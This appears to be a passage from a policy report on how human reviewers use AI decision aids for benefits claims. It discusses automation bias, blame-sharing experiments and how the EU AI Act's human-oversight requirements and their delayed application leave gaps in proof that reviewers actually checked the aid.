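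Whether people can share the blame may also matter. Aschauer reports an experiment in which experienced managers forecast sales with human or algorithmic advice. Managers who could share responsibility focused on doing so, while the others focused on accuracy. They generally preferred to share responsibility with a human, who can be blamed, unless they saw the algorithm as socially competent. An office that accepts "the aid recommended it" as an excuse may therefore encourage reviewers to use the aid to protect themselves from blame. The office could make clear that the aid's recommendation never counts as a reason by itself.

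However, an employer can have good reasons for a "use the tool" rule. *The paradoxical effects of feedback and reward on decision performance* (2009) notes that researchers have often struggled to get people to accept and rely on decision aids. Such a requirement would have helped the people in the 1986 experiment who abandoned a useful rule for predicting honours degrees.

Pressure to justify decisions could also make people abandon good advice if they feel that agreeing with the aid isn't enough of a justification. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, studied justification along with financial incentives, feedback and decision aids, and described the effects of these pressures as paradoxical. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) cite the study among accounting experiments with mixed results for incentives. An employer who puts more pressure on people with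 a good aid therefore may not improve their decisions.

Another risk is that people follow advice selectively. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch participants tended to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. They designed a follow-up to test whether telling people in advance that they will be held accountable reduces this tendency, but their abstract gives no results. The answer matters for a "give reasons" rule because a reviewer who already distrusts a group of claimants can find the aid's reasons convincing without checking them.

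### What European law asks reviewers to show

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them. Under the details reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override the output.

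These provisions cover what people are able to do, and mostly don't specify what they must do in each case. In the example of the £1,350 payslip, the office could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and the reviewer who copied the aid's explanation could still approve the claim without breaking any of these requirements. The provisions enable a reviewer to check the aid, but they don't require proof of checking or a correct outcome.

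Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, is an exception. Article 14 bars the user of the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exemptions for policing, migration and asylum. This process rule requires verification in each case, but it doesn't specify the evidence, so two people might both confirm a match by looking at the same two photographs.

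The duty concerning automation bias is hard to enforce because an inspector can't easily see whether someone remains aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses this problem and also criticises the law for placing the duty on the developer. The developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how quickly a reviewer must clear claims. Employers have duties too, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes. This requirement again concerns who does the reviewing, and an employer can meet it without asking what the reviewers looked at.

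Moreover, the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, including decisions about benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety laws, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that introduces an aid in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have more than three years before the oversight rules apply.

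The same regulation weakened a duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

More detailed instructions may still come, since the regulation provides for Commission guidelines on applying the articles about human oversight and employers' duties. These could say what evidence of oversight an office should keep. Technical standards could also help, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets the official ones. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still being developed. For now, an office that wants its reviewers to record the payslip figure will have to write that rule itself.
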